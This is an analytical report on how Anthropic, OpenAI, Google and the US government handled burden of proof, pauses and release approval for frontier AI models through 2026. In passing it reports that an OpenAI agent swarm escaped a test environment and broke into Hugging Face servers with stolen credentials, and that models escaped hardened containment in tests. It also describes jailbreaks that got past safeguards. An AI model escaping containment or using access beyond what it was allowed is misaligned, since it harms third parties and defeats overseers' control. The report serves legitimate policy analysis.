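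The first version of the policy relied on tests specified in advance. From October 2024, version 2 required Anthropic to make an affirmative case that each model was far enough below the thresholds. If it could not, version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed it to "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". This is the stricter wording of an if-then commitment, in which the developer must rule out an ability.

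| What Anthropic could show | What followed under version 2.2 |
|---|---|
| The model was far enough below the threshold | Release with the baseline safeguards |
| The model might or might not have crossed the threshold | Stronger safeguards, and a check that the model did not need the level above |
| The model needed stronger safeguards that were not ready | Prompt steps to bring the risk down to an acceptable level, and a pause if that failed |

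The full assessment applied only to models that were notably more capable than the last one assessed, which meant a fourfold increase in "effective compute" or six months of accumulated improvements. For smaller steps, the default was to proceed without further testing unless the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, asked for it.

Anthropic could also adjust the standard of proof. In its log of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) admits that in the first year it finished one round of tests three days late, left basic elicitation methods out of some tests, and did not design the tests in one area to show the safety margin that the policy required. It judged that these lapses added minimal risk. Version 2 then doubled the interval between tests to six months and dropped the numerical margin. Anthropic explained that short intervals led to rushed tests and that nobody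 could yet predict the margin with confidence. Both changes may have been sensible, but Anthropic did not need anyone outside the company to agree to them.

### Claude Opus 4 and the unclear result

The rule for unclear results mattered in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. The relevant threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic scientific training, such as an undergraduate degree, make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them.

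Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some proxy tasks, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested before, but neither finding showed that it had crossed the threshold. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the company ruled out the need for ASL-4 but could not rule out the need for ASL-3. It adds that models take longer to assess as they approach a threshold.

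The inconclusive result led Anthropic to release Opus 4 with the stronger ASL-3 safeguards instead of halting, and it continued to test the model. Anthropic could do this because it had started preparing the safeguards after launching Sonnet 3.7, when it saw that the next model might need them. When it released Opus 4, Anthropic wrote that it might remove or adjust the safeguards if later tests put the model below the threshold.

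The main protection against misuse was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that screen requests and answers in real time and block help with dangerous work. Anthropic used more than 100 security controls to guard against theft of the model's weights. One of them limits how fast data can leave Anthropic's systems, which would slow a thief down because the weights are so large.

Under the cutoff formula, safeguards can justify releasing a model whose danger is uncertain because they reduce the harm, H, even though they leave the probability of danger, p, unchanged. With H/D at 99, the cutoff is 1%, so the company should hold a model that has a 5% chance of being dangerous. If safeguards prevented 90% of the harm, H/D would fall to 9.9 and the cutoff would rise to about 9%, so the company should release the same model. The developer then has to show that the safeguards would prevent that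 much harm.

The evidence on that point was mixed. Outside testers, some of whom Anthropic paid for each flaw they found, had discovered a few potentially effective jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards), which Anthropic said it had found ways to fix. The classifiers at first covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also covered three other kinds. In the same month, version 2.2 narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that a jailbreak available to many users was a more likely route to these weapons than theft of the model by one of the few employees capable of it. That argument is plausible, but the change made the standard easier to meet just as Anthropic began to apply it.

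### A threshold that needed subjective judgement

Version 2.2 also set a threshold for AI research, which a model would cross if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The company would then need ASL-3 security and a written case that identified the main risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explained how the company had reduced them to acceptable levels.

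At first Anthropic had an easy way to rule this ability out. If a model could not do a wide range of software tasks that take a skilled person two to eight hours, the company could assume it was also below the research threshold. Like other proxy tests, this one can't rule the ability out once a model passes it.

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold. It added that confidently ruling the ability out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a sabotage risk report on Opus 4.6. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic had promised such a report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable.

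Anthropic thus judged that the model was below the threshold but did part of what the policy would have required for a model above it. That was more cautious than relying on the judgement alone. But under version 2.2, a model was treated as having crossed the threshold unless Anthropic could show otherwise, and the company can nearly always do so if a subjective case is enough. Mowshowitz thought that with Opus 4.6 Anthropic was already deciding mostly by whether its own arguments seemed reasonable.

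Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the policy. The new version removed the threshold that had become so hard to rule out and kept only a much higher research threshold. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic also dropped its promise to write a case showing that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels, although its new reports might contain some of the same analysis.

### What version 3.0 dropped and what it kept

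Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 on 24 February and explained what had gone wrong. It had expected the thresholds to be clear enough to persuade other companies and governments to act. But its models had entered a "zone of ambiguity", most clearly in biology, where they passed most of the quick tests and slower laboratory work had not settled how dangerous they were. Anthropic had applied safeguards as a precaution, but because it was uncertain about the danger, it had a weak case for asking others to do the same.

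Anthropic gave two other reasons for the rewrite: the political climate had turned against regulation, and a company acting alone could not meet the requirements at the higher levels. The research organisation RAND considers its top security standard, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, "currently not possible".

The new policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company plans to do itself from what it thinks every leading developer should do:

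| Ability | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep the ASL-3 protections or better ones | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Helping expert teams make new and far worse weapons | Apply protections of that strength to more uses, and advise policymakers | The same argument for well-resourced attackers, which probably requires much stronger security |
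| Sabotage by an AI system with access to sensitive work | Describe the risk and the monitoring in regular reports | A strong argument that the system will not carry out such sabotage |
| Automating or greatly speeding up AI research | Ambitious security research, full records of AI development, alignment assessments and outside review | A strong argument covering all users, malicious employees and the models themselves |

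Each recommendation on the right places the burden of proof on the developer. The recommendations would amount to default halt if regulators adopted them. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them unilaterally.

Anthropic retained some commitments that do not depend on its rivals. It has to maintain the ASL-3 protections and publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The reports cover all its public models and any internal model that poses significantly more risk. In them, Anthropic has to explain why the benefits justify the risks and acknowledge when a model is dangerous in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the danger from other companies' models. Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. It calls these public goals, not hard commitments.

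The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a Risk Report is adequate and whether to go ahead. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the directors, must also approve the report. A report needs outside review only if it covers a model above the research threshold and its public version omits important information.

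An appendix still requires Anthropic to delay in two cases. If Anthropic has or will soon have a model above the research threshold, and "clear evidence" shows that no competitor will soon have one, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. If strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic must delay until its own precautions are at least as good. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that it will often lack the information to tell whether either case applies. Uncertainty about a model led to stronger safeguards under version 2.2, whereas under the appendix Anthropic has no duty to delay without clear evidence about its competitors.

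Williams and Freund describe the same reversal as a change in starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not match them. Under the new one, it begins with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors do, or if it has a clear lead.

### The case for dropping the pause

Anthropic mainly argues that the danger depends on what all developers do. If it stopped while others went on, it says, the least careful companies would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. As the earlier example of a careful developer and a careless rival showed, this justifies going ahead only if the careful company's presence reduces the danger from the others by more than its own models add to it. Anthropic has had some influence: OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies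 within months of the first version, and some companies copied its use of classifiers for biological weapons. But Williams and Freund worry that companies that modelled their policies on Anthropic's will now weaken them without adopting its new reports.

The other argument concerns honesty. A company is tempted not to declare that a model has crossed a threshold when doing so would trigger a pause or very burdensome safeguards. Suppose the evidence about a model is evenly balanced. If declaring the threshold crossed means adding a classifier, as it did in May 2025, the company can easily err on the side of caution. If it means stopping for two years while engineers build defences against foreign intelligence services, the company may start to find the same evidence reassuring.

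Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, says he saw this pressure at Anthropic. He thinks it is easier to write honestly about a model's risks when the conclusion does not trigger a penalty the company considers unreasonable. This is a serious objection to strict default-halt rules that a company applies to itself, but a weaker one to rules applied by an outside reviewer, who would not bear the consequences of the halt.

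### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic did make this promise and that people relied on it. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum where much of this debate took place. Habryka says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. When a critic complained that the conditions for a pause were unclear, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger replied that they were very clear and that the critic could not have read the policy. Hubinger later explained that he had meant only that the policy drew clear lines, not that Anthropic would never move them.

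Mowshowitz and Habryka object that Anthropic gained trust and political goodwill from a commitment that it then withdrew, which gives people less reason to rely on its new commitments. They do not think Anthropic should have kept the old policy regardless of the consequences. Habryka calls it "obviously unworkable", and Mowshowitz prefers an open change to silently breaking the rules just before a release.

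Karnofsky replies that a pause by one company was never a core aim of these policies. He hoped they would push companies to build safeguards and give governments something to turn into law, and he regrets that the first version gave such a strong impression of a unilateral promise. He also expected the policy to change fundamentally as the company learned. One forum commenter objects that people expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, not to remove the if-then structure.

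Another commenter questioned the idea of a "careful" developer. A company can stop being careful, and it has done so if it moves as fast as its least careful rival. Anthropic's argument for staying in the race therefore depends on what it does differently from its rivals while racing, which the Risk Reports are supposed to show.

Critics also asked what a commitment is worth if the company can change it. Anthropic's board can amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Karnofsky says this is not easy in practice, since the rewrite took a year after he began pushing for it in February 2025. The delay is evidence that the policy is difficult to change, but the leadership still got the change it wanted.

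People also disagree about what a pause would achieve. Williams and Freund think it would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and might have moved others to act. They think a report that calls the risk unacceptably high but still justifies the release would not have the same effect. Karnofsky thinks that in the politics of early 2026 a unilateral pause would have made Anthropic look alarmist and encouraged its rivals. He accepts that a unilateral pause might be right in some future circumstances, but doubts that anyone can specify those circumstances well enough in advance to commit to pausing.

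Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about version 3.0 but became more positive as they studied it. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an openly weaker policy to one the company would not follow. They still wanted additions such as minimum staffing for the safety goals or board approval before Anthropic releases models above a certain level of ability. They also note that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of the public reports.

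### Four revisions in four months

Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026. Version 3.1 clarified that the company could still pause whenever it saw fit. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers, which gave someone other than management a little more power over the evidence.

Version 3.3 changed the higher biology threshold. Previously, a model crossed it by significantly helping a capable team make weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. Now the model must be able to replace one of the few hundred leading specialists such a team would otherwise have to recruit, but the weapon need only be about as destructive as COVID-19. Because the new threshold requires a more capable model but a less destructive weapon, it is not obvious which version a model would cross first.

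Anthropic changed the research threshold in versions 3.1 and 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Under version 3.4 (2026), the threshold is met if AI models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress that plausibly comes largely from automated research.

Doubling here means making two years of progress in one. If computing power and better methods together normally make AI training 9 times as effective each year, doubling the pace would make it 81 times as effective (9 × 9). The new pace must be double both the pace Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest extended pace seen without much help from AI.

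The second comparison can make a large difference. Suppose a shortage of chips would have cut the yearly factor from 9 to 3, but automated research keeps it at 9. AI has then doubled the pace compared with what would have happened without it, because one year now brings two years' worth of progress (3 × 3 = 9). But the threshold is not met, because progress is no faster than before. Anthropic says it wants to detect the start of a runaway acceleration, and steady progress is not one. Under this definition, AI could also be doing a large share of the research before any duty applies.

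On 2 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as current. By then the company had met some of its roadmap goals. According to *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, in October it completed an automated system for finding jailbreaks, nearly three months ahead of its target. The goal required the system to match or exceed everything that outside participants in the company's reward programme had found. This is some evidence that a public goal can lead a company to do the work without the threat of a pause, although Anthropic expected to be able to meet this goal from the start and judged the result itself.

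### The judgements of November 2026

In November 2026 Anthropic judged that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher biology threshold. It already treated an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, as having reached the lower one. Mowshowitz agreed about Mythos 5.2 but doubted that tests for these thresholds would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance. Crossing the higher threshold would not have required a halt. For a model above it, Anthropic plans to extend ASL-3-strength protections to more uses and advise policymakers on the most worrying threats.

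Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares two documents that Anthropic issued a day apart, which reach different conclusions about the research threshold. The safety report for Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, concludes that the model has not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". On 10 November, in a filing for its share sale, Anthropic told investors it had determined that the threshold was met. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

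Zinner notes that both statements can be true because the policy counts an expected doubling as well as an observed one. Anthropic declared the threshold met before any model had clearly crossed it, which critics had feared a company would avoid doing. But the declaration committed Anthropic to much less than it would have under the old policy. It triggered security, monitoring and reporting plans, and would require a delay only with clear evidence about competitors, which is hard to obtain while OpenAI and Google have models of similar strength.

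At the end of the month, Anthropic slowed down anyway. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026), quoting a TechCrunch report, describes a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, in pre-training the next model to improve the company's security. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models. These are different gates, since a company can hold back a finished model while it trains the next, or release the finished model while it delays training the next.

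In April, Mowshowitz promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at a significant cost to itself. Six weeks is short by that standard, and *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares jumped on the news. The pause Anthropic promised in 2023 would have lasted until the safeguards were adequate, whereas this one had a planned restart date, although the company left room to extend it.

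In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), presents the company's recent steps as voluntary and proposes laws that would set speed limits for everyone. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Under that test, the company continues unless it concludes that safety is impossible, whereas in 2024 it had to satisfy itself that each model was far enough from danger.

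### Where the burden lay at each date

Anthropic weighed the evidence itself throughout, so the burden of proof was always one that the company owed to its own management and board. What changed was the proposition that needed proof and what happened without it:

| Date | What needed proof | What happened if the evidence was unclear |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | That safeguards matched the level of ability shown by tests chosen in advance | The policy relied on a safety margin in the tests |
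| October 2024 | That the model was far enough below each threshold | Anthropic had to treat the model as dangerous and add safeguards, or pause if it could not |
| May 2025, Claude Opus 4 | The same | Release with ASL-3 safeguards |
| 10 February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 | The same, but partly by subjective judgement | Release with a sabotage risk report |
| From 24 February 2026 | For a duty to delay, that Anthropic had a clear lead or that its competitors had contained the risk | No duty to delay, but a duty to explain the decision in a Risk Report |
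| November 2026 | The same | A voluntary delay of at least six weeks |

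## OpenAI and Google DeepMind: who approves a release and who can stop it

When several people review a release, the default depends on the kind of power each of them has. A release can't happen until someone with an approval right says yes, but it goes ahead unless someone with a right to intervene stops it. At OpenAI, the chief executive has an approval right and the board has a right to intervene. At Google, the approval right belongs to a body that the company does not name.

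### The chain of decisions at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers models that could cause severe harm, which the company defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own improvement. Each has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model that reaches High, and also during development if the model reaches Critical.

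Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests and sends the results to its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold, or it can ask for slower, more thorough work, such as a laboratory study. If the model has crossed a threshold, the group also judges the safeguards. It can then recommend release, request more evidence or propose stricter terms.

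The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision. The same leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, whose decision is final within the group. Leadership can also decide without the group, so its members cannot hold back a model by delaying, or "filibuster", as OpenAI puts it.

In an update for the Paris AI summit in February 2025, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the board's Safety and Security Committee had the authority to delay a release until the company had resolved safety concerns. Under its April 2025 framework, a release does not need approval from the committee or the board, but the committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision.

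| Who | Power over a release | Effect of silence |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group | Recommends | Leadership can decide without it |
| Chief executive or designee | Approves | The model waits |
| Safety and Security Committee | Reviews, and may delay | The release goes ahead |
| Board | May reverse the decision | The release stands |
| Outside testers | Supply evidence if OpenAI asks for it | The release goes ahead |

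OpenAI's process is default halt, because the chief executive has to approve a release. But the chief executive also runs the business, and anyone more independent can only object. The framework sets no minimum time between the chief executive's decision and the launch, so the board's power is most useful if the directors hear about a release early. They could still reverse the decision after the launch, unless OpenAI had published the model's weights.

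OpenAI could give the committee an approval right instead. That would protect against a release the directors did not know about, but it would slow down OpenAI, which releases models more often than it used to. Directors who had to approve every release might also start doing so without reading the evidence.

### High and Critical without proof

The framework has no fixed rule for inconclusive results. If automated test results stay below preset levels, the advisory group may conclude that the model is below the threshold, but it can also ask for further study or rely on its overall judgement. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, which is a reason for caution but does not determine the group's decision.

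OpenAI has sometimes chosen the cautious reading of uncertain evidence. In July 2025 it released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer, and treated it as High in biology. OpenAI applied the stronger safeguards although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Anthropic had done much the same with Claude Opus 4 two months earlier, but Anthropic's policy required it to, while OpenAI's advisory group could have asked for more research or judged that the model was below the threshold.

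Coulton (2025) reports in *OpenAI* that by December 2025 the company was planning as though its new models could pose a high risk. Assuming this in advance avoids an argument over each inconclusive result and gives staff time to build safeguards before a model is finished.

A Critical rating has much larger consequences, because the 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The first test of this rule came in August 2026. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in its upcoming model Astra and slowed work on it. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the threshold.

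Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model did meet it. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. It was the first model OpenAI had rated Critical.

OpenAI therefore slowed down while the evidence was still inconclusive, before its framework required a halt. Once it had confirmed the danger, it specified stronger safeguards for Astra's release. The framework allows this because the halt lasts only until OpenAI has specified safeguards that it judges suitable.

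### What OpenAI has changed since April 2025

Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025, still appears to be the current published version. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) added a Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices fit new legal requirements, but described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. In 2025 the company expected to update that framework before any model reached Critical, but it was still preparing the new version in mid-August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). It rated Astra Critical on 1 September.

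The main changes in practice concern training. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In response, OpenAI tightened its controls and paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success.

It also introduced a strict default for security alerts. eWeek reports that if staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm, the flagged process stops. The process therefore also stops if an engineer misses the alert or cannot decide what it means. This rule is easier to accept here than at a public release, because a false alarm may interrupt only one process. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power that the monitored work requires.

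On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a broader gate, under which developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a full safety case, but OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" and was still working on a framework for the practice. The proposal would put a burden of proof on the developer well before release, even for models below Critical.

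In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described tests in which the company's strongest models attacked its new containment. The models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. The post also discussed resuming frontier training with stronger defences. A developer could use tests like these in a safety case.

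### Google's unnamed approver

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) governs the models of Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory. Version 3.1 came out on 17 April 2026 and was still the newest in late September (Rijo, 2026, *Google raises security to level 2+*). Its main thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, are levels at which a model could contribute to severe harm unless Google adds safeguards. The new version also has lower "tracked" levels for harm that is significant but not severe.

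Default halt also applies to a model that has reached either kind of level. The model can go to outside users only after "the appropriate governance function" has judged the remaining risk acceptable. For a critical level, the evidence must include a safety case.

Google does not say who approves a release. The one-paragraph governance section of its framework mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews but does not name a committee. frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the section thin and criticises the reliance on internal judgement. An outsider can at least ask whether OpenAI's board committee reviewed a particular release, but cannot tell whether Google's approver is independent of the managers who want to launch the model.

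The approval rule also has limits. Google makes a full assessment before the first external release of a new model. It repeats the assessment for a later version only if that version has meaningfully greater abilities that could undermine the earlier case for release. Google may also skip the full assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if the approver accepts the risk.

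The two companies' rules differ most before a model leaves the building:

| Stage | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| External release | The chief executive or a designee decides | The governance function must accept the remaining risk |
| Internal use | A model rated High in cybersecurity needs safeguards against misalignment before large-scale use | High-risk uses need approval if the model has reached a level for AI research or for evading oversight |
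| Further training | Must halt at Critical until OpenAI has specified safeguards | Needs adequate security, but no approval of deployment safeguards |

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published in December 2025, found no clear commitment in Google's framework to put development on hold. Version 3.1 of the framework, released later, does not clearly add one. It lists the conditions under which further development poses an acceptable risk but does not commit Google to stop training if the model fails to meet them.

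Google treats inconclusive evidence differently depending on the danger. For weapons and cyberattacks, the rules apply once an assessment "indicates" that a model has reached a critical level. Google also sets an alert threshold slightly below each critical level, which prompts a closer look. These thresholds protect better when a model's capabilities rise gradually than when they jump.

A model reaches Google's tracked level for evading human oversight if its abilities mean that, without further safeguards, Google "cannot rule out" that it would significantly undermine human control. An inconclusive result can therefore trigger the rules. Google must then assess the risk periodically and add safeguards to internal use if the risk is unacceptable. External release and high-risk internal use both require Google's approval, which it can still give if it judges the model very unlikely to have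 the tendencies that would make it dangerous.

On 30 September 2026, Google announced that it would withhold its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the general public for the time being and begin with a limited release, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). OpenAI had earlier started GPT-5.6 with a limited preview. Google's decision shows that it will sometimes delay general access, but one case cannot show how often its approver overrules a launch team.

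### When a rival releases a dangerous model

Both companies measure a model's dangerous abilities against a baseline that excludes today's AI. The baseline is the tools available in 2021 for OpenAI's High threshold in biology, and no generative AI for Google's misuse levels. A rival's release therefore cannot make a new model look less capable, but both companies do consider rivals when deciding whether safeguards are good enough.

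OpenAI may lower its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's, and share information to support that claim.

Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 95% of dangerous requests, and a rival releases an equally capable model that blocks 60%. OpenAI could block only 80% and still have the stronger safeguards. Whether this added to the danger would depend on the marginal risk, since some of the people OpenAI no longer blocked could have got the same help from the rival. The condition about overall risk therefore matters even if OpenAI's safeguards remain stronger than its rival's.

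Google has a looser version of this rule. If other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, Google can conclude that its own release adds little risk. It can also treat its security as adequate if it matches that of similar models. The rule does not require Google to announce such a judgement or to keep stronger safeguards than its rival. At both companies, a rival's weak safeguards can lower the standard a model has to meet, although the written default stays the same.

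### What an objection needs

A right to intervene is useful only if someone knows about the danger, has time to act and can speak safely. OpenAI employees may ask for a summary of the test results and of the advisory group's recommendation on capability levels, with limits for highly sensitive information. They can also report suspected breaches of the framework. Outside testers depend on OpenAI for access. Google aims to share information with governments if a model at a critical level poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, but Google itself judges whether a model poses such a risk.

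Nothing in OpenAI's framework guarantees a delay while someone investigates a concern, so an employee who discovers a flaw the day before a launch would have to persuade the leadership or the board immediately. Requiring the company to circulate its evidence a week before each release would help if an objection during that week suspended the launch.

Whether staff can speak up safely became a public issue in October 2026, when news broke that OpenAI had dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It described a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

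The researchers dispute this. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He replied that talking to METR was part of his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring and, according to the researchers' letter, took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

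The fired researchers addressed their letter to the Safety Advisory Group, the Safety and Security Committee and OpenAI's Mission Advisory Council, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). The first two advise on releases and can intervene in them. In the letter, the researchers expressed concern that communications about the dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". They also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to allow outside safety monitors inside the company.

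The public accounts do not show who is right, because OpenAI did not describe the information or the violations. Companies have legitimate reasons to protect some material, such as security details that could help an attacker. But even if OpenAI's account is correct, the dismissals could lead employees who do not know what the three did wrong to avoid permitted conversations with evaluators as well as forbidden ones. The letter is evidence that the researchers feared this effect, but it does not show how many colleagues have stopped raising concerns.

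The chance that someone objects to a release could depend heavily on employees' willingness to speak. Suppose an employee has an 80% chance of learning about a serious flaw, a 75% chance of having time to report it, and a 50% chance of being willing to do so, which together give a 30% chance of an objection. If three such employees act independently, the chance that at least one objects is about 66%. If each employee's chance of being willing to speak falls to 25%, the chance of at least one objection falls to about 39%. It could be lower still if all three are afraid for the same reason.

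An approval right partly protects against this problem, because a worried reviewer can hold a model by not signing. But the approver still needs honest information from staff, and a manager can punish a refusal to sign as easily as an objection. OpenAI could reduce the uncertainty by publishing rules on what employees may tell an outside evaluator, and by letting someone outside the management chain review any dismissal that involves such contact. Whistleblower laws may protect some disclosures, but employees who have to rely on them may already have lost their jobs.

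## How the United States government reviewed AI models in 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed an order that set up US government reviews of AI models. The order did not give the government even a right to object, but that month it began to act as though it had an approval right over new models. Before the end of June, the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to take its two newest models offline, and OpenAI was waiting for the government's agreement before releasing GPT-5.6 to the public.

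### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

The full text of Executive Order 14409 is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Much of it concerns the security of government computers. The third section gave several agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to set up a system for reviewing AI models:

- Clause (a) requires a classified benchmark for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.
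- Clause (b) requires a voluntary framework. Under it, developers can ask whether a model they are building would qualify, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" that will get it early.
- Clause (c) denies that the section authorises any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models.

The benchmark tests only cyber abilities, so the ability to help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify a model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of further gaps if major developers decline to take part or if 30 days is too short to find the risks.

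The order's 30-day period comes before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", though news reports often describe it as a review before public release. The order sets no time limit between the release to those partners and the release to the public.

The order also has no rule that lets reviewers extend the period or forbid the release if they are still worried on day 30, so the developer may go ahead. The FDA, by contrast, can impose a hold during its 30-day period for new drug trials.

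A provision near the end of the order preserves every power that agencies already have under other laws, and it turned out to matter more than the 30 days. Because of this provision, clause (c) limits what officials can do under the order's third section but not what the Commerce Department can do under export law.

A stricter earlier draft proposed a mandatory 90-day review, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*. Trump cancelled the signing on 21 May and said that the order might get in the way of America's lead over China and other countries (Roll Call, 2026). The longer period would not have settled whether deployment halts or proceeds by default, because reviewers could still reach day 90 without an answer.

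### Eighteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a few trusted partners. The US government helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the release.

The government then learned that researchers at Amazon had reported a way around those safeguards. With the right prompts, Fable 5 identified several software flaws and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a directive from the Commerce Department. It had ninety minutes to comply, according to the *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), which the campaign group Protect Democracy filed in a later lawsuit.

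Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the directive required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, even a foreign employee at its American offices. The company had no immediate, reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

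The department based the directive partly on a regulation about exports that carry an "unacceptable risk" of reaching foreign military intelligence. It had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. In three opinions between 2009 and 2014, it had advised companies that using software remotely, without receiving the underlying code or technology, is not an export. Congress was considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department power over remote access. This suggests that some legislators thought the department lacked that power. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive. The controls ended a week later.

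Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complains that the government's letter gave no specific details of the danger and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. The government could impose the controls first, and Anthropic then had to persuade officials to lift them, whereas even the 1938 drug law required the government to offer a hearing before it suspended a drug already on sale.

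Anthropic's main defence was that the marginal risk was small. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several less capable models could find the same flaws, and every model the company tested, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

If releasing a dangerous model is 99 times as bad as holding back a safe one, the cutoff for halting a model is a 1% chance that it is dangerous. If other models would have made 95% of the harm possible anyway, the cutoff rises to about 17%.

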